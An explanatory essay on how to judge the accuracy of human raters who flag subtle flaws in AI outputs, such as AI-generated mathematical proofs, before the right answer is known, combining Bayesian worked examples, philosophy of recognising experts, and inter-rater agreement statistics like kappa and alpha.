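# How to validate human raters who find subtle flaws in AI outputs before the right answer is known

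## What it means to validate a rater before the answer is known

In work on AI, a rater is a person who judges whether an output contains a flaw, such as a gap in a proof or a wrong dose in medical advice. Validating a rater means finding out how accurate those judgements are, usually by comparing them with an answer key. But some raters report flaws that nobody else sees, in outputs that have no answer key yet. These raters may have noticed something the others missed, or they may be mistaken.

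In February 2026, a team at Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that a group of mathematicians had published to find out whether AI systems could solve them. Three outside specialists judged Aletheia's proof for the eighth problem correct, but a mathematician inside the company had reservations. The team then asked more people, and in the end five of seven experts judged the proof correct and two thought it incomplete (Feng, Jung et al., *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026). One of the two asked for more detail on a step where the proof smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along the edges.

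According to Feng and colleagues, the seven hardly disagreed about the mathematics. None of them reported an actual error, and most found parts of the argument sketchy, but they disagreed over whether a proof in that state is "publishable after minor revisions". Feng and colleagues built the system, but their account may well be correct, and it means that one has to decide what counts as a flaw before scoring any rater. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, with most of the assessments coming from the Sienickis' own review project. It distinguishes four outcomes: a checker may confirm an error, find that a necessary step lacks sufficient justification, find an omission that a reader can repair without changing the claim, or not have checked deeply enough to say.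 Whether a rater who reports a repairable omission is right depends on how strict the standard is.

A flag is a rater's report that an output is flawed under a standard set in advance. A lone flag is a flag from only one rater, on an output the other raters passed. The ground truth is whether the output is flawed, regardless of anyone's judgement.

A flag raised by only one checker can turn out to be right or wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by AI systems found no error in the draft, but another program, OSVerify, then found one and suggested repairs. (The checkers here were machines, and the account seems to come from OSVerify's own developers, so it is more useful as an illustration than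 as a measurement.) Sienicki and Sienicki describe a flag that turned out to be wrong. In an early audit of one of the OpenAI proofs, the auditors objected that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round, and they could support the objection with a counterexample. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, the mark that turns an event into its complement. The counterexample refuted a formula that was not in the manuscript, and the auditors withdrew the flag. Both objections were specific and technical, and a reader without the expertise to check them would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

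### Who knows the truth, and when

Sometimes the tester already knows the answer, either from planting the flaw or from better-qualified experts whose answer is withheld from the raters. A Google DeepMind researcher describes such a test in the talk *Scalable Oversight*. Raters judge whether an AI system's statements are factual, with and without an AI assistant, and the team compares their accuracy in the two conditions. The team chose fact-checking partly because its ground truth is arguably more objective than that of judgements about quality or preference. The tester can then validate raters by counting how often their judgements match the answer key, provided that the key is right, but it may contain errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), a paper on AI systems that check proofs, attributes most of the stronger models' "false negatives" to annotation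 errors in the original dataset.

In other cases, the right answer becomes known after the rater has judged. OpenAI also ran a model on the First Proof problems and published the attempts on 14 February 2026. It at first believed that its proof for the second problem was likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged the proof incorrect, based on the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. A rater who had recorded a flag against that proof on the first day could have been scored as correct within a week. This kind of scoring works only if someone later checks the answer and the check is more reliable than the original judgement.

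The right answer may also never become known, often because a full check would take longer than the output is worth. On questions of value, people also disagree about what would make an answer right. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, discussing how people can continue to oversee AI systems, hold that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, although a given person may report those values badly under time pressure. A commenter objected that people's answers shift with the framing of the question and with what they have read, so no single notion of accuracy fits them. If the objection holds, a rater who flags a reply as callous cannot be more accurate than colleagues who passed it, at least not in the way that a rater of proofs can be. The measures of accuracy that follow apply only where there is a fact to get right.

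### The measures, on one example

Suppose that a rater reads 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed, and that somebody knows which 50.

Sensitivity is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags. At a sensitivity of 0.80, she flags 40 of the 50 flawed outputs and misses 10. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that she passes. At a specificity of 0.96, she passes 912 of the 950 sound outputs and wrongly flags the other 38. Precision is the share of her flags that are right, here 40 of 78, or 51%.

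So a rater who catches 80% of flawed outputs and clears 96% of sound ones is still wrong in almost half of her flags. Sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by nineteen to one, so even a 4% error rate on them produces nearly as many false flags as correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, the same rater's precision would be 83%; if only 10 were, it would be 17%. Precision depends on the set of outputs as well as the rater, so a figure measured on an easy set cannot be applied to a hard one.

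A rater who understands nothing and flags 78 outputs at random would be right about 4 of them on average. He would flag as many outputs as she does, so without the key, we couldn't tell the two apart by counting their flags.

Reliability is how far judgements repeat, either across raters or when one rater reads the same output twice. Validity is how far they match the ground truth. A rater who flags the same 78 outputs on a second reading is perfectly reliable, but 38 of her flags are still wrong. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes a similar problem with an AI judge. Researchers raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent by adding examples to its prompt, but acknowledged that it might now be making the same mistakes consistently. A rater who passes an output on one reading and flags it on another, by the same standard, was wrong one of those times. Poor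 reliability within a rater therefore counts against that rater, but good reliability proves little. Reliability across raters is harder to interpret, because a lone flag lowers it whether the flag is right or wrong.

### What a lone flag is worth

Suppose two colleagues read the same 1,000 outputs, and both pass an output that the rater flagged. The simplest estimate of the probability that the flag is right assumes conditional independence, which means that among outputs that are truly flawed, and likewise among those that are not, one rater's error doesn't make another's more or less likely.

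In the first case, the rater's two colleagues are weak, each with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.98. Each misses 70% of the flawed outputs, so both miss 49% (0.70 × 0.70), and about 19.6 of the rater's 40 true flags are ones that only she raised. Both colleagues pass 96% of the sound outputs (0.98 × 0.98), so about 36.5 of her 38 false flags are also hers alone. The chance that a flag only she raised is right is therefore 19.6 out of 56.1, or 35%.

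If the colleagues are instead as good as she is, both miss a flawed output only 4% of the time. Only she raises 1.6 of her 40 true flags and 35 of her false ones, so the chance that a flag she alone raised is correct falls to about 4%.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. The odds that a lone flag is right are

(flawed outputs ÷ sound outputs) × (flagger's sensitivity ÷ (1 − flagger's specificity)) × ((1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, once for each silent colleague).

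With weak colleagues, this gives odds of 50/950 × 0.80/0.04 × (0.70/0.98)², or about 0.54, which corresponds to the earlier 35%. A colleague who flags flawed and sound outputs at the same rate contributes a factor of exactly 1, so their pass doesn't change the odds.

| The two silent colleagues | True lone flags | False lone flags | Chance that a lone flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.30 and 0.98), independent errors | 19.6 | 36.5 | 35% |
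| As good as the flagger, independent errors | 1.6 | 35.0 | 4% |
| As good as the flagger, identical errors | 8.0 | 36.5 | 18% |

Five percent of the outputs are flawed. When only one rater flags an output and the other raters are weak, that output is seven times as likely to be flawed as one drawn at random, so it would be reckless to ignore the flag. If the other raters are strong, the flagged output is, if anything, slightly less likely to be flawed than a random one.

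The last row of the table drops the assumption that the colleagues err independently. If the two strong colleagues trained in the same place and always err together, the second pass adds nothing to the first, and the chance that the flag is right rises from 4% to 18%. Worse, the colleagues may share a blind spot, a type of flaw that most raters miss for the same reason. If all 50 flaws were of this type and neither colleague could see them, all 40 true flags would be lone flags, and a lone flag would be right 53% of the time, however well the colleagues do on other work.

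The number of flaws caught also depends on how a developer combines raters' flags. If the developer pools the rater with the two weak colleagues and rejects an output only when at least two of the three flag it, the vote catches about 21 of the 50 flaws, with 2 false alarms. The rater alone would have caught 40. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* tests the opposite rule on AI checkers, running several checks in parallel and counting a proof as incorrect if any one of them reports an error, and reports that this significantly improved performance on many proof-checking benchmarks. In the example, that rule would catch 45 of the 50 flaws, with 74 false alarms. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and on how accurate the raters are, which nobody knows when the right answers are still unknown.

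The central difficulty is that judging a dissent requires knowing how accurate the dissenter and her colleagues are, but without an answer key, much of the evidence about their accuracy is the record of who dissented from whom. A tester who starts by trusting the majority will count each lone flag as a false alarm and conclude that the flagger has poor specificity, while one who starts by trusting the flagger will count the same outputs as misses by the colleagues and conclude that they have poor sensitivity. Either way, the conclusion follows from the starting assumption. The pattern of flags does hold some information, since in the example the rater raises about 56 lone flags beside weak colleagues and only 37 beside strong ones. But extracting it requires assumptions about how the raters' errors are related, and conditional independence is among the easiest of these to doubt.

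### Why the question matters for AI

Bridgers and colleagues point out that developers use human judgements to train, evaluate and monitor AI models. If a developer discards a lone rater's correct flag as noise, training will reward outputs that contain the flaw, and tests marked by the majority who missed it will not reveal it. Acting on false flags also does harm, because it penalises sound outputs.

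Few people can settle such disputes. Huyen observes that most people can tell whether a first grader's solution is wrong, but few can do so at the doctoral level. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had taught the team how difficult it can be to check results. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 expert referees for ten problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

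Arrangements of that size can no longer handle the volume. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and within a day it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on, and OpenAI revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found only one with a formal verification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

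Formal verification solves part of the problem, but part still needs human judgement. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came with Lean code, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but it took people to notice that it differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convinced. If one of the five reported a gap and the other four passed the proof, nobody outside the committee could currently tell who was right.

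Several kinds of evidence can substitute for the missing answer. Some of it comes from the raters: arguments that might help an outsider recognise an expert, agreement between raters, each rater's own consistency, statistical models fitted to the record of flags, and scores for how well one rater's reports predict another's. The rest comes from planted flaws, checks that arrive late, benchmarks and proofs that experts re-examined, and the convergence of expert judgement over the years.

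## Philosophical arguments about recognising an expert from outside

A developer who has to decide whether to believe a lone flag usually knows less about the subject than the rater who raised it, and less than the colleagues who passed the output. Philosophers have long asked whether someone in that position can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another. A short argument suggests not:

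1. To tell who is right about a matter, one must be able to judge the matter oneself.
2. An outsider cannot judge the matter.
3. So an outsider cannot tell who is right.

The conclusion follows if the competence premise (1) and the outsider premise (2) are both true.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias suggests that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what oneself and other people do and do not know. Socrates asks whether someone with this knowledge could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He argues that medicine is the science of health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor has to judge whether what the doctor says and does about them is correct, which requires medical knowledge. Someone who knew only about knowledge in general could tell at most that the doctor knew something, but not what. Socrates concludes that people can recognise only practitioners of their own craft,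 "as craftsmen usually can".

If Socrates is right, a specialist in rating cannot pick out good raters of mathematical proofs for a developer without also knowing mathematics. But a patient who knows no medicine can often see whether the fever went down. This is weak evidence of the doctor's skill, since patients sometimes recover in spite of their doctors, but Socrates does not use it. Most replies to the sceptical argument start from facts like this, which an outsider can observe and which help indicate who the expert is.

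### What an outsider can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time or ability to become an expert himself. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror can judge their competence without having seen the crime, by finding out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can similarly judge experts in intellectual subjects. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

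Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which the novice cannot judge true or false, and exoteric ones, which the novice can check. If enough of the argument is exoteric, the novice can accept the conclusion on its merits, and then the outsider premise is false. Goldman thinks this is difficult, because much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and so is how well the evidence supports the conclusion. But it can happen. In the case of the dropped overbar, although the auditors' counterexample was esoteric, a reader with no mathematics could have compared the extracted text with the PDF and seen that a mark was missing.

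A novice who cannot follow the arguments may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a rebuttal, superior knowledge would explain the pattern. The novice is judging the debaters rather than the question they dispute, so this kind of evidence counts against the competence premise. Goldman is cautious about this evidence, since quick and smooth answers can also come from coaching. A further problem with raters is that they usually give an objection when they flag an output but often give no argument when they pass one, so a contest of arguments favours whoever objects. A rater who always had another objection ready would win every time, even if all the outputs were sound.

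An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. One can learn who paid for a report without understanding oncology, so this too counts against the competence premise. There would be similar reason to doubt a rater who earns a bonus for each flag or owns shares in the company whose model is under test. But evidence of bias helps only when one side is more biased than the other, and an outsider will find it hard to detect a bias that a whole field shares. A rater with no stake in the result may also be bad at finding flaws.

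Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can score some of an expert's past answers without knowing the field, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time (esoteric) may be one that novices can check at another (exoteric). In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. The outsider premise is therefore false of some old questions, and the outsider can use an expert's record on those questions to decide whom to trust on a new one, contrary to the competence premise. This works only where the answers eventually become known and somebody collects them, which Goldman concedes a juror cannot do during a trial.

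### Why more experts may add nothing

That leaves the agreement of other experts and their appraisals. In both cases the novice relies on people who can judge the matter, so the competence premise is false if that reliance is justified. But the sceptic can then ask how the novice knows that these people are any good.

Goldman's argument about numbers begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who learns that a thousand followers agree with the guru has no more reason to believe him than before. The general version uses Bayes' theorem. Let H be a hypothesis that two experts, X and Y, both believe. X's belief multiplies the odds that H is true by

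P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no further evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, provided the rate is 40% whether X is right or wrong.

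A second rater's agreement adds evidence even if he is only partly independent of the first. Take the rater from the earlier example, who passes 96% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. Her pass multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 4.8. If an equally good rater works independently and also passes it, the odds are multiplied by another 4.8, for a total of about 23. If the second rater copies her verdict, the total stays at 4.8. If he reads her verdict and then does some checking of his own, confirming 95% of her correct passes and 50% of her mistaken ones, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9, for a total of about 9. Goldman describes two ways of being partly independent. The second person may reach the belief by a separate route, such as another experiment, or may start from the first person's reasons and remain capable of rejecting them.

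In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle about non-independent experts is true in general and argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above does assume that X's reliability is known. For an outsider who doesn't know how reliable X is, the choice of competent people to follow X rather than somebody else might be evidence that X is reliable, though a thousand people who all chose X for the same reason provide little more evidence than one.

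Goldman argues that experts should not be presumed independent, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by some common third expert. He was replying to John Pollock, who had suggested treating experts as independent until there is evidence that they are not. Raters who learned from the same guidelines also share an influence, which is a problem for the statistical models too. Goldman also concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other, so five raters who pass an output do not automatically outweigh one who flags it.

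Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods, and accepted the propositions, that the authorities consider fundamental. A degree is decent evidence of ordinary competence. But if everyone in the field overlooks the same flaws, the examiners cannot test for them, and a rater who can see them gets no credit. The sceptic can still ask who certified the certifiers, and Goldman answers by returning to track records. Once outsiders have confirmed directly that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust the people whom those experts trained or vouch for.

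### Fields where only experts recognise experts

This solution needs at least some experts whose success is visible from outside. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks what happens in fields that have none. He calls a field obvious if it has tests whose results an ordinary adult can read. Axe-throwing is obvious, and so is aeronautical engineering taken as a whole, since planes rarely fall down. A subtle field has no such tests. Number theory is one of his plausible examples: to his own inexpert eye, a good proof looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. (Machines now generate good proofs as well, which can hardly have made this easier for him.)

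A subtle field can gain credibility from its connection to an obvious one. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is both subtle and isolated from any obvious field. The competence premise is true of cognitive islands, because only an expert can recognise another expert there. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

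Most AI outputs that raters check for factual flaws are probably not on an island. Bad code sometimes crashes, and an outsider can use Lean to check a formal proof. But someone still has to compare the Lean code with the paper, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Nguyen calls near-islands like these, where tests exist but are obscure and difficult to interpret, "cognitive swamps". His example is high-end finance.

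Nguyen argues that experts are of some use even on an island, where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi had argued that moral experts are useless, because only non-experts need their advice and non-experts cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees and that partial experts consult other experts all the time. But if a partial expert judges others by how far they agree with him, it is hard to see how he could recognise someone better than himself. Nguyen's answer is to look at how the agreement came about. In one of his cases, an academic adviser keeps producing arguments against his considered views, and on reflection he usually finds them better than his own. In another, a friend points out details in an artwork that he had missed, and he then sees that they matter. He ends up agreeing with both, but they repeatedly got there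 first, which is a reason to think they see more than he does.

Raters can use this test on each other. If a rater's colleagues pass outputs but keep conceding the flaws she then shows them, they have some reason to take her next flag seriously, even before they understand it. It is less clear how far this trust should extend. Nguyen also describes relying on a friend in an area where his judgement is poor, because the friend is sound in the areas where Nguyen can check. This assumes that the skill carries over, but a rater who reliably finds slips in algebra may be no good at spotting an unjustified limit.

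The remedy also works only if the judge is roughly competent to begin with. A person with bad judgement will choose advisers who share it, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and says it can happen without laziness or bad faith. He considers letting everyone influence one's beliefs instead of choosing advisers, but in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models this helps only if confident people tend to be correct. For now, he thinks there is no escape. And because people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who the best experts are, an island cannot have a credential that everyone accepts. A team of raters might therefore learn which member to defer to but have no credential that would convince an outsider.

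Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* defines the standard of beauty as the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with strong sense and delicate sentiment who have practised, made comparisons and freed themselves from prejudice. Hume himself asks how to recognise them. His critics charge him with circularity. They say he defines good works as the ones true judges approve, and true judges as the people who approve good works. Scoring raters against each other's flags is circular in the same way.

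*Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) defends Hume against the charge of circularity by pointing out that some works have pleased audiences for centuries, which identifies good art without relying on the judges. Such works also yield general rules, which a critic can use to show that she notices more than other people. In Windsor's example, two visitors to the National Gallery are looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, and one remarks that a disciple's far hand is too large. The other had missed it, and after enough episodes like this he would do well to admit that his companion has the finer taste. The test of time is slow and not entirely dependable, since Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. But the defence does show that breaking the circle among raters takes some flawed outputs that somebody has identified without relying on the raters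 under test.

With factual flaws, the circle affects only what people can know, because a wrong dose is wrong whatever the raters think of it. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume says that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, but harder to prove. Each man noticed a flaw that the other missed, so a vote would have gone against both.

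He also observes that the way to test a palate is with small ingredients in a mixture, not strong flavours. Likewise, a developer will learn little about whether a rater can find subtle flaws by seeing her find glaring ones.

### Experience and fluent talk

Even without answers to score, one can ask whether a rater has had the chance to become good at the task. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure, disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and if the person has practised for a long time with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not. Kahneman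 and Klein also warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An outsider can often find out whether a job meets the two conditions without being able to do it, which is one more reason to doubt the competence premise.

A rater of novel AI outputs only partly meets the condition of regularity. An invalid step is invalid no matter who wrote it, and a mathematician who has refereed papers for decades may have learned which phrases tend to hide a gap in the argument. But she learned those signs from human authors, and AI systems may make different mistakes in equally confident prose. Developers also replace the systems so often that signs that worked on one may fail on the next.

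The rater gets worse feedback, because she may wait years to find out whether a flag was right, and if she passes a flawed output and nobody else catches the flaw, she will never find out. Her colleagues do react promptly, but if she learns from their reactions, she learns to agree with them. So her feeling that something is wrong with a new kind of output, without a stated reason, may justify a second look but does not justify much trust. Mizrahi is even more sceptical. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. If Kahneman and Klein are right, how far this applies will vary by task.

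A developer should not turn down a rater of proofs merely because she has never proved a comparable theorem. A person can evidently acquire much of a specialist's understanding without being able to do the specialist's work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field competently. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among specialists. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. In one test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same written questions, and most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

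But answering questions about a field is a different task from finding an error in a new argument, and the test does not show that Collins could have done the second. If physicists cannot tell from the answers which person does physics, a developer who knows no physics will not be able to tell from fluent talk. Someone who learned the subject mostly by listening to specialists has probably also picked up their blind spots, and if so, her agreement with them adds little.

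### Finding a flaw and checking a reported one

Suppose an AI output includes the claim that 8,051 is prime, and a rater flags it. If she gives no reason, other people have to decide whether to trust her. If she writes that 83 × 97 = 8,051, her reputation no longer matters, because anyone who can multiply can confirm the flag, even if they have no idea how to look for factors.

Finding a flaw and checking a reported flaw are different skills. In a long proof, the finder has to suspect one step among hundreds, while the checker is told which step to examine and what is supposedly wrong with it. Hume similarly noticed that many people perceive beauty in art only faintly on their own, but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. In such cases the outsider premise is false, because an outsider who could not have judged the output alone can judge the part that matters with the rater's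 help.

A specific reason is also harder to get right by luck. Goldman says that a lucky guess may answer a yes-or-no question, but is unlikely to pick the right medicine from tens of thousands. A rater who flags outputs at random will sometimes flag a flawed one, but will hardly ever identify the faulty line and correctly explain what is wrong with it.

How much a rater's reason tells us about her flag depends on how well the person checking it can tell good objections from bad ones. When the rater in the earlier example worked beside two weak colleagues, 35% of the flags that only she raised were correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one of those colleagues reads her reason for such a flag, and that he accepts 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones. If he accepts this one, the chance that the flag is correct rises to 71%, and if he rejects it, the chance falls to about 6%.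 His reaction to her reason is much stronger evidence than his original decision not to flag the flaw. But if a persuasive rater could talk him into mistaken objections as easily as correct ones, his acceptance would add nothing, for the same reason that a follower's agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion.

This can go wrong in several ways. The checkers may understand the objection but disagree about the standard, as happened with Aletheia's proof. An omission can be hard to confirm, because verifying that a proof never deals with a certain case means checking every part of it, and may require understanding the whole proof. The reason may also be correct about the wrong thing. The auditors' counterexample applied to the text without its overbar, so anyone who checked only the counterexample would have confirmed a false flag.

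Checkers can also fail to see a flaw that someone has shown them. Windsor says of art that a viewer without the necessary delicacy will never find a stroke fine, however often someone points it out. Colleagues who lack some concept may likewise reject a correct flag, and feel surer of their original pass afterwards. Hume advises answering a bad critic by starting from a principle he accepts, illustrating it with examples he finds convincing, and then showing that it applies to the disputed case. A rater can often do something similar by applying the suspect step to a simpler problem, where it leads to a result everyone knows is false. If the step would also prove that 1 = 2, her colleagues can see that something is wrong without understanding the rest of the proof.

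Some raters will notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and a developer who counts only flags with checkable reasons will lose those flags. Reasons are also much less useful for validating passes. A rater can support a flag by pointing to one faulty step, but pointing to a sound step doesn't show that the rest of the output is sound. So even if her colleagues check and agree with every reason she gives, they learn about her precision but not her sensitivity, because nobody has counted the flaws she missed.

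## Agreement between raters and consistency within one rater

Without an answer key, a developer can still count how often two raters give the same verdict. When flaws are rare, this count makes the raters look better than they are. Suppose two raters read the same 100 outputs and each flags 5, but they have only 2 flags in common. They both pass 92 outputs, so they agree on 94. But two people who each flagged 5% of outputs at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because they would both pass an output 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both flag it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

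Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these two raters, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If both raters pass all 100 outputs, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, kappa is then undefined rather than 1.

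Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed, works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It also works on graded scales, where a large gap between two ratings can count for more than a small one. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the pool of all ratings would differ. The two raters disagree on 6% of the outputs. Their 200 verdicts include 10 flags, so the expected disagreement is about 9.5%. Alpha is therefore also about 0.37.

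### Where the cut-offs come from

In 1977 the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed names for ranges of kappa. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, and other researchers have since redrawn them. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) call values of 0.80 and above "excellent" and treat 0.60 as the minimum for acceptable agreement in *GTBench*, a test of AI systems on graph theory.

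The usual cut-offs for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives them as above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong claims. These cut-offs don't account for the harm a wrong rating does, which depends on how the ratings are used. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, reports coefficients without Landis and Koch's verbal labels, on the grounds that the bands are a convention and not a calibrated scale.

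### What rare flaws do to kappa

A fixed cut-off is especially misleading when flaws are rare. The table below pairs the rater from the earlier example, who flags 80% of flawed outputs and passes 96% of sound ones, with a colleague who has the same rates and whose errors are independent of hers. Only the share of flawed outputs changes.

| Share of outputs that are flawed | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
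|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 51% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 91% | 86% | 0.38 |
| 1% | 92% | 91% | 0.13 |

As flaws become rarer, the raters agree more often but their kappa falls from "moderate" to "slight". When 1% of outputs are flawed, a batch of 1,000 contains 10 flaws, and both raters catch about 6 of them. Each rater also raises about 40 false alarms, nearly all on different outputs from the other's. The low kappa partly reflects the fact that most of their flags are now wrong, but it also depends on how rare flaws are in the batch. A developer who compared kappa on a flaw-rich test set with kappa on routine work would therefore wrongly conclude that the raters had got worse.

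Graded scores can also produce a low kappa despite close agreement. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading extracted statements, gives an illustrative example in which three graders score four items. They agree closely on three of the four, yet kappa is −0.32. Eleven of the twelve scores lie between 7 and 10, so little disagreement is expected by chance, and one low score is enough to push kappa below zero.

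Some researchers therefore also report the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses it alongside kappa for physicians' judgements because it is less sensitive to how common each verdict is. But PABAK is misleading for a developer who cares about subtle flaws, because it can be high even when two raters never flag the same output. The two raters who agreed on 94 outputs have a PABAK of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.37. If none of their flags had coincided, they would still have agreed on 90 outputs, and PABAK would be 0.80, while kappa would be −0.05.

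Reporting agreement on flags separately is more informative. Of the ten flags that the two raters raised, four (40%) matched a flag from the other rater. This figure also shows how little evidence there is. Kappa would have been 0.58 if the raters had one more flagged output in common, and 0.16 if they had one fewer.

### How far experts agree

Recent studies of experts who judge AI outputs, or the data behind AI systems, report coefficients from "fair" to "almost perfect".

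Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, asked three practising dermatologists to look for problems in a public collection of skin photographs, with 400 cases for each type of problem. Nader and colleagues had three experienced university graders judge AI-written proofs for 11 graduate problems. In Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, the vendor Redpine tested its own literature search tool, and three PhD-level biomedical experts judged whether AI answers stated particular claims. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts classified information sources under written standards. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 "skills" (add-on capabilities) for medical research agents.

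| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | 3 dermatologists | Are two images near-duplicates? | alpha 0.91 |
| Gröger and colleagues | 3 dermatologists | Is the diagnosis clearly wrong? | alpha 0.42 |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | 2 domain experts | What type of source is this? | alpha 0.83 |
| Nader and colleagues | 3 university graders | Is the proof correct? | mean kappa 0.68 and 0.61, for two ways of prompting the AI |
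| Dorm and Vesterbacka | 3 biomedical experts | Does the answer state the claim? | alpha 0.53 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | 2 experts | Which grade does the skill deserve? | weighted kappa 0.27 |

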